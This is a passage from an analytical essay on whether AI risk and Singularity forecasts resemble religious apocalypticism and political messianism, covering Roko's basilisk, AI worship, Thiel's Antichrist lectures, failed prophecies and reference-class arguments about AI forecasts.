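Moravec had more direct sources than the Book of Revelation. Geraci explains in *Engineering Prophecies* that Moravec drew on Arthur C. Clarke and other science fiction authors, and first published the idea in 1978 in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine. Those authors may have absorbed Christian themes themselves, but someone would have to trace that influence too. The wish to escape death also need not come from Christianity. The hero of the *Epic of Gilgamesh* seeks eternal life in a story much older than any Jewish apocalypse. Geraci adds that the apocalyptic parallels call Moravec's predictions into question,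 which is a further inference.

Lagerkvist and colleagues use the term *prophetic memory* for templates from biblical tradition that speakers reproduce without intending to or noticing, which could explain how biblical forms reach people who never cite the Bible. They apply the idea to executives, scientists and writers, including Altman, Yudkowsky and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari has warned that AI might put out "the light of consciousness itself" and leave the universe in utter darkness. There is a similar image in Jeremiah, where the prophet foresees the ruin of his country and looks to the heavens, "and they had no light", which recalls the darkness before creation in Genesis.

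The match with Jeremiah is striking, but other examples are weaker. When Altman predicted in an interview that "we'll see" a serious challenge to Google's search engine, Lagerkvist and colleagues likened him to a biblical seer, since two Hebrew words for a prophet come from verbs of seeing. They concede that the phrase may sound commonplace but reply that it matters who says it. Harari denies being a prophet, and they point out that the prophet Amos denied it too. If the theory fits both speakers who claim to be prophets and speakers who deny it, neither response can count as evidence.

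Another difficulty is their choice of texts. They searched for material that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times", and picked passages that showed the rhetoric they wanted to study. They say they weren't aiming for a complete survey. This is a reasonable way to find examples for close reading, but it can't show how common the pattern is or whether it came from the Bible. A stronger test would compare these speakers with people who forecast interest rates, who also say "we will see", or with AI scientists who grew up with little exposure to biblical religion.

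Historians have had a similar argument about whether the idea of progress came from religion. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith claimed that it was a secular form of the Christian hope for the end of history. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that Christianity had taught people to ask where history was heading, but the end it promised never came. In his view, people then stretched the idea of progress to answer that question, which it wasn't made for. Moynihan finds Blumenberg more enlightening and suspects that something similar is happening with existential risk. On this view, people may have inherited the question from religion and found the answer elsewhere, so a resemblance between the religious and secular answers doesn't show that one came from the other.

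Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of Geraci's account but thinks its history leaves out race and Islam. To fill the gap, Ali points to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who cast the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist and whose ideas later influenced Columbus. This example shows how much history a theory of descent from ancient Judaea to Silicon Valley would have to cover. Ali also suggests that talk of existential risk may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping white people dominant. His evidence includes that most of those involved are white Western men. That would also be true if the field had started among computer scientists and philosophers at Western universities, so it doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

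### What the stories do for believers

The historian of religions David Chidester uses the term *authentic fake* for a set of practices that is fraudulent as religion but still serves real religious functions, such as giving people a sense of transcendence, a purpose and a community. Geraci applies the term to *transhumanism* as practised by those who hope for mind uploading. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and some have formed groups like the Order of Cosmic Engineers.

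Chidester defines religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition is so broad that a philosophy seminar on whether animals have rights would arguably meet at least the part about the subhuman. Transhumanism fits it easily too, so we don't learn much by calling transhumanism religious in this sense.

It is also unclear how many people use the ideas this way. Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, recruited partly through a website for them, and 30% had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. But plenty of people read about the Singularity for entertainment. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before.

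The anthropologist Beth Singler, who has looked more closely at how such ideas affect people, argues in Geraci and Robinson's summary that anxiety underlies both hope and fear in apocalyptic visions of AI. She found the hope at a small transhumanist conference in Britain, where one speaker wanted technology to end suffering in all sentient beings and urged the audience to do more than write journal articles. This hope began from distress at the world as it is, much like the alienation on Geraci's list. When Singler remarked that the group's search for an ultimate good sounded rather like talk about God, the members firmly denied it.

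Her example of despair is *Roko's basilisk*. In 2010 a user named Roko suggested on LessWrong, a web forum about rational thinking, that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish everyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped build it, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. Just hearing the argument would put a person in danger, so people named it after the mythical creature that kills with a look.

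Yudkowsky, who co-founded the forum, wrote that Roko's post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers" (quoted in Singler, 2016, *dont read this post*), and he banned the topic. According to the encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk*, the ban lasted five years, and people later dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential.

The basilisk argument has the structure of Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is the better bet because the stakes are infinite. Suppose *p* is the chance that the basilisk will exist and punish those who didn't help build it, *D* is the harm it would do to you, and *c* is what you would give up by helping. Helping looks worthwhile when *pD* > *c*, and when *D* is very large, even a tiny *p* is enough. A standard objection to Pascal is that some other god might punish you for believing in this one, and similarly,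 some other AI might punish the people who built the basilisk. If the chance of that is *q* and the harm is the same, helping is worthwhile only when (*p* − *q*)*D* > *c*, and nobody has a good reason to think that *p* is larger than *q*. Another objection, which doesn't apply to God, is that by the time the basilisk existed, punishing people couldn't change what they had done, so the threat works only on those who expect it to be carried out anyway.

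In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler treats the episode as *implicit religion*, in which people who regard themselves as secular think or behave in ways that resemble religion. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* quotes her as saying it's interesting to see this in an "explicitly secular community". The basilisk has more in common with a god than most imagined AI systems, since it judges people by what they knew and did. The episode also shows that an argument about AI can cause fear that resembles the fear of hell.

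But one thread can't show what most people on the forum believed, and the moderator suppressed the idea rather than preaching it. The case for AI risk also doesn't depend on the idea, since a misaligned superintelligence seeking the Earth's energy and materials would have no reason to care who had helped build it.

### People who do worship AI

A few people have literally made AI an object of devotion. In 2015, the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a short-lived church called Way of the Future to promote "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". Theta Noir, a more recent spiritual and artistic collective, looks forward to a benevolent superintelligence it calls MENA. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* counts both Way of the Future and Roko's basilisk as "literal" examples of religious belief in technology. The description fits the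 church better, because Levandowski wanted to create something to worship, while Roko made an argument about incentives.

*Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "GPTheology" for treating ChatGPT and similar systems as semi-divine oracles. The researchers used a language model to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual statements from 2,051 posts and comments on six Reddit forums, then grouped the statements into 29 narratives. Some users hoped that AI would make them immortal, and others feared it as the Antichrist. The paper also lists parallels between AI and religion, matching prompts with prayers and the Singularity with the end times.

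The study concludes that new belief systems are developing around AI, and says the religious language came from users, not the researchers. But the researchers searched for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so they were bound to find such language. Their search terms for prayer and ritual also included "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice", which describe habits many people have without any reverence. Some of the users who sounded most devout were plainly joking, like the one who says "please" to chatbots in the hope that the machines will spare him when the revolution comes. The study shows that people talk about AI in religious terms, but it can't show how many of them are sincere.

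Several of the examples Cheres and colleagues mention involve AI used within an existing religion. A temple in Malaysia has an AI version of the sea goddess Mazu that answers worshippers' questions, and a church in Switzerland offered advice from an AI Jesus. People who consult these systems can revere Mazu or Jesus without thinking the software is divine.

Worship of AI and concern about its risks can lead people to opposite goals. Levandowski's church wanted to create a godlike AI, while those who fear that such an AI would kill everyone want to stop people from building it. Someone could both fear and worship an AI, as people have done with gods, but accepting the argument about risk doesn't require revering the machine.

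## The Singularity compared with political messianism

Few people worship AI, but hopes of salvation don't always involve a god. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, millions of people expected a revolution, a party or a leader to end injustice for good. Some writers see the Singularity as a recent version of this hope, in which a machine takes the place of the party.

### Cohn's five marks

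The word "millenarianism" has a narrow and a broad sense, as Svenungsson explains in *Millenarianism*. Narrowly, it means belief in the thousand-year kingdom of the saints that the Book of Revelation places before the last judgment. Broadly, it covers the expectations of imminent and radical improvement on earth that this idea has inspired. The historian Norman Cohn gave the broad sense its best-known definition in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*. Millenarians, according to Cohn, expect a salvation that is:

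1. collective, because the faithful will enjoy it as a group
2. terrestrial, because it will happen on this earth and not in heaven
3. imminent, because it will come soon and suddenly
4. total, because it will make life perfect and not just better
5. miraculous, because supernatural powers will bring it about or help to.

Cohn wanted to explain his own century as well as the Middle Ages. The British Academy's memoir *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn* (2009) explains that the book traced the apocalyptic beliefs of Nazis and Communists back to medieval heresy. The fifth mark doesn't fit Communists well, since they didn't expect a miracle. Other scholars have loosened the definition. CDAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism*, an entry in an online dictionary of such movements, reports that Catherine Wessinger's influential definition allows salvation in heaven and includes "secular"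 cases, such as groups that expect help from aliens. A definition this loose can also cover beliefs about AI, but we learn less about a belief by showing that it fits.

### Salvation through politics

*Political messianism* is millenarian hope placed in a leader, party, class or revolution. The historian Jacob Talmon used the term in *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952), which traces the idea to eighteenth-century French thinkers. In Talmon's account, they came to believe that there was one harmonious order of society, that people could discover it by reason, and that history was leading people towards it. On this view, anyone who understood the perfect order would want it, so its opponents had to be ignorant or wicked, and forcing them to accept it could count as setting them free.

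Revolutionary Marxism is the standard example of political messianism. Marx and Engels thought capitalism would go through repeated crises until the workers overthrew it. The workers would rule for a time, then classes would disappear and the state would wither away. Lenin added a disciplined party to lead the workers. This hope has the first four of Cohn's marks. It lacks the fifth, but the laws of history played much the same role as God's plan because they seemed to guarantee the result.

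The comparison fits the doctrine of Marxist parties better than it fits their members, many of whom wanted shorter hours and higher wages and might have joined without any promise of a classless society. One can also doubt how much eighteenth-century philosophy explains about the Soviet Union, which came out of a world war and a civil war.

### The two hopes side by side

Kurzweil's books offer the clearest Singularity story to compare with Marxism. The warning about misaligned AI differs from both, so it needs a separate column.

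| | Revolutionary Marxism | Kurzweil's Singularity | Warning about misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what saves people? | The working class, led by its party | Machine intelligence that people merge with | Nobody, unless people save themselves |
| When? | After capitalism's final crisis | Around 2045 | Uncertain, perhaps within years |
| What must people do first? | Organise and seize power | Stay alive until then | Solve alignment or stop building |
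| Who is prepared? | Workers who understand their position | Those who adopt the technology | No group that would escape |
| What follows? | A classless society | An end to ageing and death | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| What if a date passes? | Leaders postpone the final stage | 2045 is still to come | Forecasters revise their estimates |

Kurzweil's account of the Singularity has most of Cohn's marks of millenarianism. It fits the first, collective salvation, a little less well because people could upload their minds one at a time. Like Marxism, it replaces the miracle with a law, in this case one about computing. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* compares the hopeful view of AI with postmillennialism, the Christian belief that people gradually build the millennium themselves. It classes the fearful view as apocalyptic.

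The biggest mismatch is that the AI in the third column may be hostile, or at least indifferent. Believers wait for a messiah because they know he is on their side. People who fear misaligned AI don't know what goals it would have, and many would prefer that it never arrived. Those who hope for rule by a benevolent AI are much closer to political messianism.

The Singularity also differs from the coming of a messiah because it depends on people building AI. Believers don't think people can create a messiah or prevent a true one from coming. The contrast with a revolution is weaker, because people make revolutions too. But Marx thought capitalism itself would drive workers to revolt, whereas a few companies build the most advanced AI, and governments could in principle stop them.

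Someone who worries about misaligned AI has more in common with the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, one of Marx's opponents, than with the revolutionaries he was warning. Bakunin argued in the 1870s that a workers' state would put a small minority in power, and that former workers would stop representing the workers once they governed. The people who set up the new power would then be unable to get rid of it.

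One recent story combines the hope and the fear. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously*, discusses scenarios by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario the group recommends, people slow down, ensure alignment before 2040, and then hold an "End Of The World Party" with champagne while they wait for superintelligence. A less dramatic alternative, in which nobody builds it, gets only a few short paragraphs. Wennerberg suspects that the forecasters find the end of the world a little thrilling, but this is a guess about their feelings. Their own, more mundane explanation is that they think a permanent halt is unrealistic.

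### Is progress a secular religion?

Marxism and the Singularity might resemble religion because both inherited ideas from it. Karl Löwith made the general case for this kind of inheritance in *Meaning in History*, which starts with nineteenth-century thinkers and works backwards to the Bible. He read the *Communist Manifesto* as a story of salvation told in economic terms, in which exploitation is the original sin, the workers are the chosen people, and the classless society is the kingdom of God on earth.

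Löwith thought the modern faith in progress had kept the Christian hope but given up its basis, which was trust in a promise from God. People who trust in progress have only the past to go on, and past progress doesn't guarantee a better future. If he was right, the weak point of Kurzweil's story is the step from "computers have improved exponentially" to "history is heading towards our fulfilment". Data on computer speeds can support the first claim but can't show that history has a purpose, which the second claim requires.

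In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), the political philosopher Eric Voegelin criticized modern mass movements for trying to achieve the Christian end of history within time, when in Christian teaching it lies outside time. He called them gnostic, after ancient sects that believed special knowledge could free them from a badly made world. He gave a central role in his account to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into three ages and expected the last to begin soon. Voegelin considered all such schemes mistaken, because history isn't over and nobody can know its overall shape.

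Voegelin's argument counts against anyone who is certain that AI will lead to paradise or to extinction. It has less force against someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten, since that person admits to not knowing. Voegelin's more practical worry was about people who believe they have special knowledge of history's course. A company convinced that only it can build superintelligence safely might come to treat regulators and rivals as obstacles to humanity's salvation.

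Hans Blumenberg argued that modern thinkers had inherited a question from Christianity but not the answer. "Secularisation" originally referred to states taking over church property, and Blumenberg thought that anyone who claimed an idea had been secularised should likewise identify what was transferred, who had owned it, and how it changed hands. He doubted that Löwith could do this for progress. In Christian belief, the end breaks into history from outside, while progress extends something people can already see happening. Blumenberg also traced the idea of progress to other sources, including astronomy, which required combining observations from many generations, and the seventeenth-century quarrel over whether modern writers could surpass the ancients.

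Blumenberg's approach suggests splitting forecasts about AI into parts. Measurements of what AI systems can do, and estimates of what they will do in two years, belong to the modest kind of progress he defended. A person can accept these and reject claims that AI will settle the meaning of history, which Blumenberg would call overextended answers to an old religious question.

The Singularity doesn't fit neatly into either Blumenberg's or Löwith's account. Its supporters predict it by extending a trend, which is how Blumenberg explained the idea of progress, but they describe it as a break beyond which nobody can see, which sounds more like the Christian end of history. Blumenberg has the stronger case on method, but Löwith's question is still useful to ask when someone goes from forecasting an outcome to promising it.

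### Hughes on how such hopes distort judgement

The sociologist James Hughes focused more on how these hopes affect people's estimates than on where the hopes came from. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) starts from research showing that personality and culture affect how people see risks. Most of those studies were about fairly ordinary dangers, such as handguns, nuclear power and radiation from mobile phones. Hughes argues that deeper biases affect how people think about threats to the whole species.

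His definition of *millennialism*, another word for millenarianism, adds a redeemer who will cast down the evil and raise up the righteous. He finds this hope in Europe, India and China, including among Chinese peasants who followed revolutionaries claiming to be the coming Buddha. He also finds it in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which appealed to science, the *Volk* and the state instead of prophecy and the Kingdom of Heaven.

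Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, sums up the distortions under four labels. Here they are with examples from the AI debate added:

- *Utopian optimism* leads people to underestimate risks. Someone who is sure that AI will cure every disease may see safety testing as a delay that costs lives.
- *Apocalyptic pessimism* leads people to overestimate them. Someone who is sure of doom may treat every new model as the one that will kill everybody.
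- *Fatalist passivity* is the belief that the outcome is already fixed, so nothing anyone does about AI will matter.
- *Exclusive messianism* is the belief that only one person or group can save everyone. A laboratory might race ahead because it trusts no other laboratory to get there first.

The last two can do harm even if a person's estimate of the risk is correct. Of two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, one might give up while the other works to prevent it.

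Hughes objected that critics sometimes dismiss worries about technology as "millennial hysteria", and he hoped that people who knew about the biases could keep the energy of millennialism without its errors. One would have to test whether knowing about the biases helps. Millennial attitudes can push an estimate up or down, so you can't tell which way to correct a forecast just by finding them in the forecaster.

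### When the date passes

Dated predictions should make it easier to tell a forecast from a faith. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that aliens were sending her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers posed as believers to join the group and waited with its members.

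No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then began to seek it. The psychologists concluded that people who have given up a lot for a belief may hold it more firmly after it proves false, and try to win converts, if others around them share it. The book became a classic illustration of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

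Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months, sending out letters and articles, and Festinger and Schachter's own notes describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to win over five teenage visitors. Within about a year, Martin said she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically. The group broke up, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

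The researchers also influenced the events they had come to observe. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. A leading follower, Charles Laughead, then passionately urged him to keep faith. Martin produced the message about the light only after Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone.

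Kelly's evidence is very damaging to the book, though it doesn't show that everyone gave up their beliefs. Martin and Laughead went on believing in messages from space, and seem to have dropped the prediction but kept the worldview that produced it. Laughead suggested to a UFO magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts this as backtracking, but it also reinterprets the prophecy as having come true.

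Other groups don't follow the book's pattern either. Kelly cites a 1962 study of Pentecostals who did not start recruiting after the disaster they predicted failed to come, and a study of a Baha'i group that lost members and conviction. Some reviews have concluded that movements often survive failed prophecies. Kelly replies that survivors are easier to find than groups that disappeared, and that two of the five groups one influential review counted as survivors had fallen apart immediately.

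Believers don't reliably become more fervent when a predicted date passes without the event. This matters for AI partly because people on both sides of the argument know the older claim that they do. The forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on the book in an essay about how groups become more extreme. The post also says that Festinger's team made a dramatic prediction and then had a chance to test it. If Kelly is right, the prediction failed and the team published the theory anyway.

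### Revised forecasts about AI

People have long been wrong about when AI would match or surpass humans. In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a human can do. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Simon was wrong. Vinge missed his first date, but his wider range hasn't ended yet.

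The AI Futures Project has changed its estimates in both directions. It published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Later that year its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave "around 2030" as his estimate. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the group's consensus was that, on the current path, an AI able to match the work of a laboratory's own researchers would arrive sometime in 2027.

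Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new information, so a changed date doesn't show that a person is rationalising. A better test is whether the person treats a failed prediction as evidence against the theory behind it.

Suppose you are 80% confident in a theory of AI progress. If it is right, there is a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of next year, and if it is wrong, there is a 10% chance. Overall, that gives the milestone a 50% chance. If the year ends without it, your confidence in the theory should be

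(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.64.

If the milestone does arrive, the same calculation gives 96%. A missed date should noticeably lower your confidence but not eliminate it. The two results, weighted by the probability of each outcome, always average to your starting confidence, here 80%. Anyone who would count an early arrival as support for a theory therefore has to count a late one against it.

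Martin's prophecy was much harder to reconcile with nothing happening. Suppose a follower was 99% sure that Martin was right, and thought that if she was, there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance of no flood. When the day passed without a flood, the follower's confidence should have dropped to about 9%.

Forecasts of disaster are harder to check, because most of them give fairly low probabilities. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally within a year. On this estimate, a normal year would be the most likely outcome. But if someone gave the same 20% every year, their estimates would imply only a 33% chance of five quiet years in a row and an 11% chance of ten, so by the tenth quiet year they ought to have lowered the number.

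The history of Marxism has examples of both kinds of response. In 1895 Engels wrote that history had proved him and Marx wrong to think Europe was ripe for revolution in 1848. He still expected socialism to win, but he now recommended elections over barricades. The Soviet Communist Party promised in 1961 that it would largely build communism by 1980. As the date approached, party theorists explained the delay by saying that a long stage called "developed socialism" had to come first, a claim that no future outcome could contradict.

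It also helps to have someone other than the forecaster score the predictions, because vague wording can save a failed prediction just as well as adding a new stage of history can. Kurzweil judged in 2010 that 86% of his predictions for 2009 had been correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to check a set of these predictions, and they rated fewer than half as true.

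A reviewer of Cohn's work in The New York Review of Books observed that believers in the coming millennium rarely study earlier movements, so their "record of 100 percent failure" doesn't trouble them. Unlike Cohn's subjects, AI forecasters publish probabilities and revise them in public. Their numbers may still be wrong, but this practice makes the forecasters easier to correct than Martin.

### Thiel's Antichrist

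The investor Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, thinks the dangerous saviour is a government. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before Christ's return. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Thiel spoke on the subject again in Paris in January 2026, in Rome in March and in Nashville that autumn.

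According to Reason (2025), which quotes leaked recordings, Thiel said that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He cited a verse from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians about people who say "peace and safety" before sudden destruction. He described Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that Thiel considers such people unwitting helpers, not villains.

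The argument is easier to judge with its steps laid out:

1. Since the atom bomb, people have had good reason to fear that science could end the world.
2. Somebody will offer them safety in return for control over dangerous technology.
3. The control has to be worldwide, because a country that stayed out could build whatever the others had banned.
4. A world government would have no rivals, and nobody could escape from it. It would also bring progress to a halt.
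5. AI is the only promising way out of stagnation, so people who want to restrict it are helping such a government to power.

The last step comes from *EA as Antichrist*, a neutral summary of Thiel's views written for effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much research on AI risk. Thiel and Sam Wolfe develop the earlier steps in *Voyages to the End of the World*, a First Things essay about four works of fiction. Their clearest example is the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions, and the Americans and Soviets unite under a world government to face it. They write that the billionaire understands that "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future". They think a Christian should refuse to choose between "Antichrist or Armageddon" and hope for new miracles and new technologies.

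Thiel in effect accuses people who warn about AI of political messianism, with a world state as their false messiah. But his own account partly fits the same pattern, since it includes a cosmic enemy, a final struggle and a technology that offers hope. He also thinks the religious part is necessary. Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025) quotes him as saying that there are rational objections to a world state, but that without the biblical context "you will never find it scary enough".

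Many of the replies concern Thiel's motives. Lichtenberg doesn't think the theology is insincere, but notes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* similarly objects that he arranges reality to suit a conclusion he had already reached. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), a hostile report on the later Nashville lectures, compares his warnings about controls on money with an old conspiracy theory about a "New World Order". Lonsdale, who has known Thiel for almost 25 years, is much friendlier in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, and argues that old models can help people think about new problems.

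Thiel's motives don't settle whether the argument is sound, and Lichtenberg has a better objection. If the people who regulate AI serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. The charge is also hard to disprove, because the verse's promise of safety would match almost any public safety measure, including a vaccination programme. Thiel's position now separates him from much of the AI industry. Tuddenham notes that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow the pace at which AI gains new abilities, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

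Other critics object on religious grounds. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* points readers to "American Heresy," an essay by Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. In July 2026 Thiel and Wolfe published a second essay, drawing on the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Solovyov's Antichrist is a charming humanitarian who wins over most Christians by giving each church what it wants. Lichtenberg replies that Solovyov distrusted people who bent theology to political ends, which makes him an uncomfortable ally for Thiel.

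Even without the Antichrist, Thiel's argument contains a reasonable worry that governments could use fear of AI to expand permanently. The magazine *Reason* connects this worry with the historian Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which argued that American government grew during emergencies and never shrank all the way back. Such an expansion would be a drawback to weigh against the danger from AI, but it doesn't affect how large that danger is.

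The third step is the weakest, and Thiel's own historical example contradicts it. He and Wolfe recall that after Hiroshima, campaigners told the public to choose between "One World or None". Instead, governments signed treaties and accepted inspections while remaining separate states. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Someone who believes that a single misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone can't accept a failure rate like that and would want much stricter controls. Thiel's worry about world government therefore applies most strongly to the people who are most afraid of AI.

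## Whether resemblance to religion is evidence against the risk

Some arguments about AI resemble religious prophecy, and people who notice this often feel that the resemblance counts against those arguments. *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 May 2022, makes the case explicitly. Briggs imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says there will be heaven on earth if people prepare properly, and that otherwise everyone will die, or worse. Briggs claims that most arguments for investing heavily in AI alignment have the same form.

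With its assumptions written out, his argument runs as follows:

1. People who warn about AI say that a godlike being may arrive soon, and that our preparations will decide whether we flourish or perish.
2. People have made many claims of this form before.
3. So far, all of them have been wrong.
4. Unless there is special evidence for it, a new claim deserves about as much trust as earlier claims of the same form.
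5. The claim about AI therefore deserves very little weight.

Briggs himself gives arguments of this form "very close to zero weight". He relies on a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. The alternative is the *inside view*, an estimate based on the details of the case. Briggs accepts that other people have inside-view reasons for worrying about AI, and says he mainly wanted to point out the similarity.

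He later added that people from cultures shaped by Judaism, Christianity or Islam may simply be using messianic language to express their hopes and fears about AI. He still thought the messianic claims were very likely wrong, but warned against becoming complacent about AI for that reason. This position is easier to defend than the original post, mostly because it claims much less.

### What a record of failure implies

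The failure of every past claim doesn't justify giving the next one a probability of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that if *s* out of *n* past claims came true, the chance that the next one will is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the new claim is like the old ones and that every possible success rate was equally likely before anyone looked at the record.

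These numbers are illustrative, since there is no agreed list of messianic claims. If none of 100 past claims came true, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%. If three came true, it is 4/102, or about 4%.

A one per cent chance of human extinction is a large risk, and it falls within the range of 0.4% to 5% that AI Impacts reported for the median views of groups such as AI researchers and forecasters. So someone could accept every premise of the argument, apply Laplace's rule, and end up about as worried as many of the people Briggs was criticising. An estimate much closer to zero requires a longer record or a more sceptical starting assumption.

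The estimate depends on how one counts the claims. A commenter on Briggs's post asked how many independent messianic claims there have been, since many of the familiar examples come from Christianity and most religions aren't especially messianic. If the 100 claims were variations on ten independent ones, the estimate would rise to 1/12, or about 8%. If every preacher who named a date counted separately and there had been 1,000 of them, it would fall to about 0.1%.

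### Reference class tennis

The choice of reference class matters even more than the count. The same commenter offered three other warnings for comparison. In 1942 a physicist warns you that atomic weapons are coming and that humanity might go extinct. In January 2020 a doctor warns you that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztec emperor that strangers have landed on the coast. A listener who dismissed these warnings on the grounds that prophets are always wrong would have made a terrible mistake.

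Not all of these examples are clear cases of a correct warning, though. The physicist was right about the weapons, but humanity has survived. The pandemic killed millions but did not threaten the species. The conquest of Mexico is evidence about what can happen once a stronger power has arrived, whereas Briggs asked whether one is coming.

Warnings are also hard to judge for accuracy once people have acted on them. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, lists the Y2K bug among failed predictions of catastrophe. But programmers spent years fixing software before 2000, so it's debatable how much the warning was exaggerated and how much the repairs prevented the harm.

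With invented records, Laplace's rule gives very different answers for three classes that could each claim to include AI:

| Reference class | Invented record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone announces that a godlike being is coming | 0 of 100 came true | 1% |
| Someone warns that a new technology will cause a catastrophe | 3 of 100 came true | 4% |
| A much better-armed power arrives in a country | 15 of 20 ended in conquest | 73% |

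Briggs replied that his own class felt like the natural place to start. It probably does to someone who thinks the argument sounds like a sermon, but a military historian might find the third class just as natural.

Comparing AI fears with earlier fears about technology, rather than with religion, doesn't settle whether the risk is real either. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) examines why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation. The number of these expected disasters, and the similar ways in which the ideas spread, suggest a common social pattern, but the essay treats the plausibility of any particular disaster as a separate question. Miron goes further in *Will AI Destroy the World?* and bets that AI will be no different, on the grounds that catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate the harm. The panic about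 automation in the 1960s is a good example of this. But Miron also mentions an astronomer who called the internet "baloney" in 1995, an economist who compared its economic impact to the fax machine's, and a Microsoft chief executive who dismissed the iPhone. Those three underestimated a new technology, so they are poor evidence against people who expect AI to change a great deal.

Long before Briggs wrote, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) called such disputes "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. A forum user known as taw had put the Singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, with an alleged success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson preferred to class it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth. From that pattern, Hanson estimated that the economy would double every week or two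 after the next such change. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious.

### When past cases are a good guide

Reference classes work very well for some problems. Yudkowsky recounts an experiment in which people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

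The students would have done better to ignore their plans and go by their own record, because their many past cases were as similar to the new one as to each other. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. There is no such set of past cases for a first superintelligence, and he thought a similarity that came with so many differences was liable to have no bearing on what would happen.

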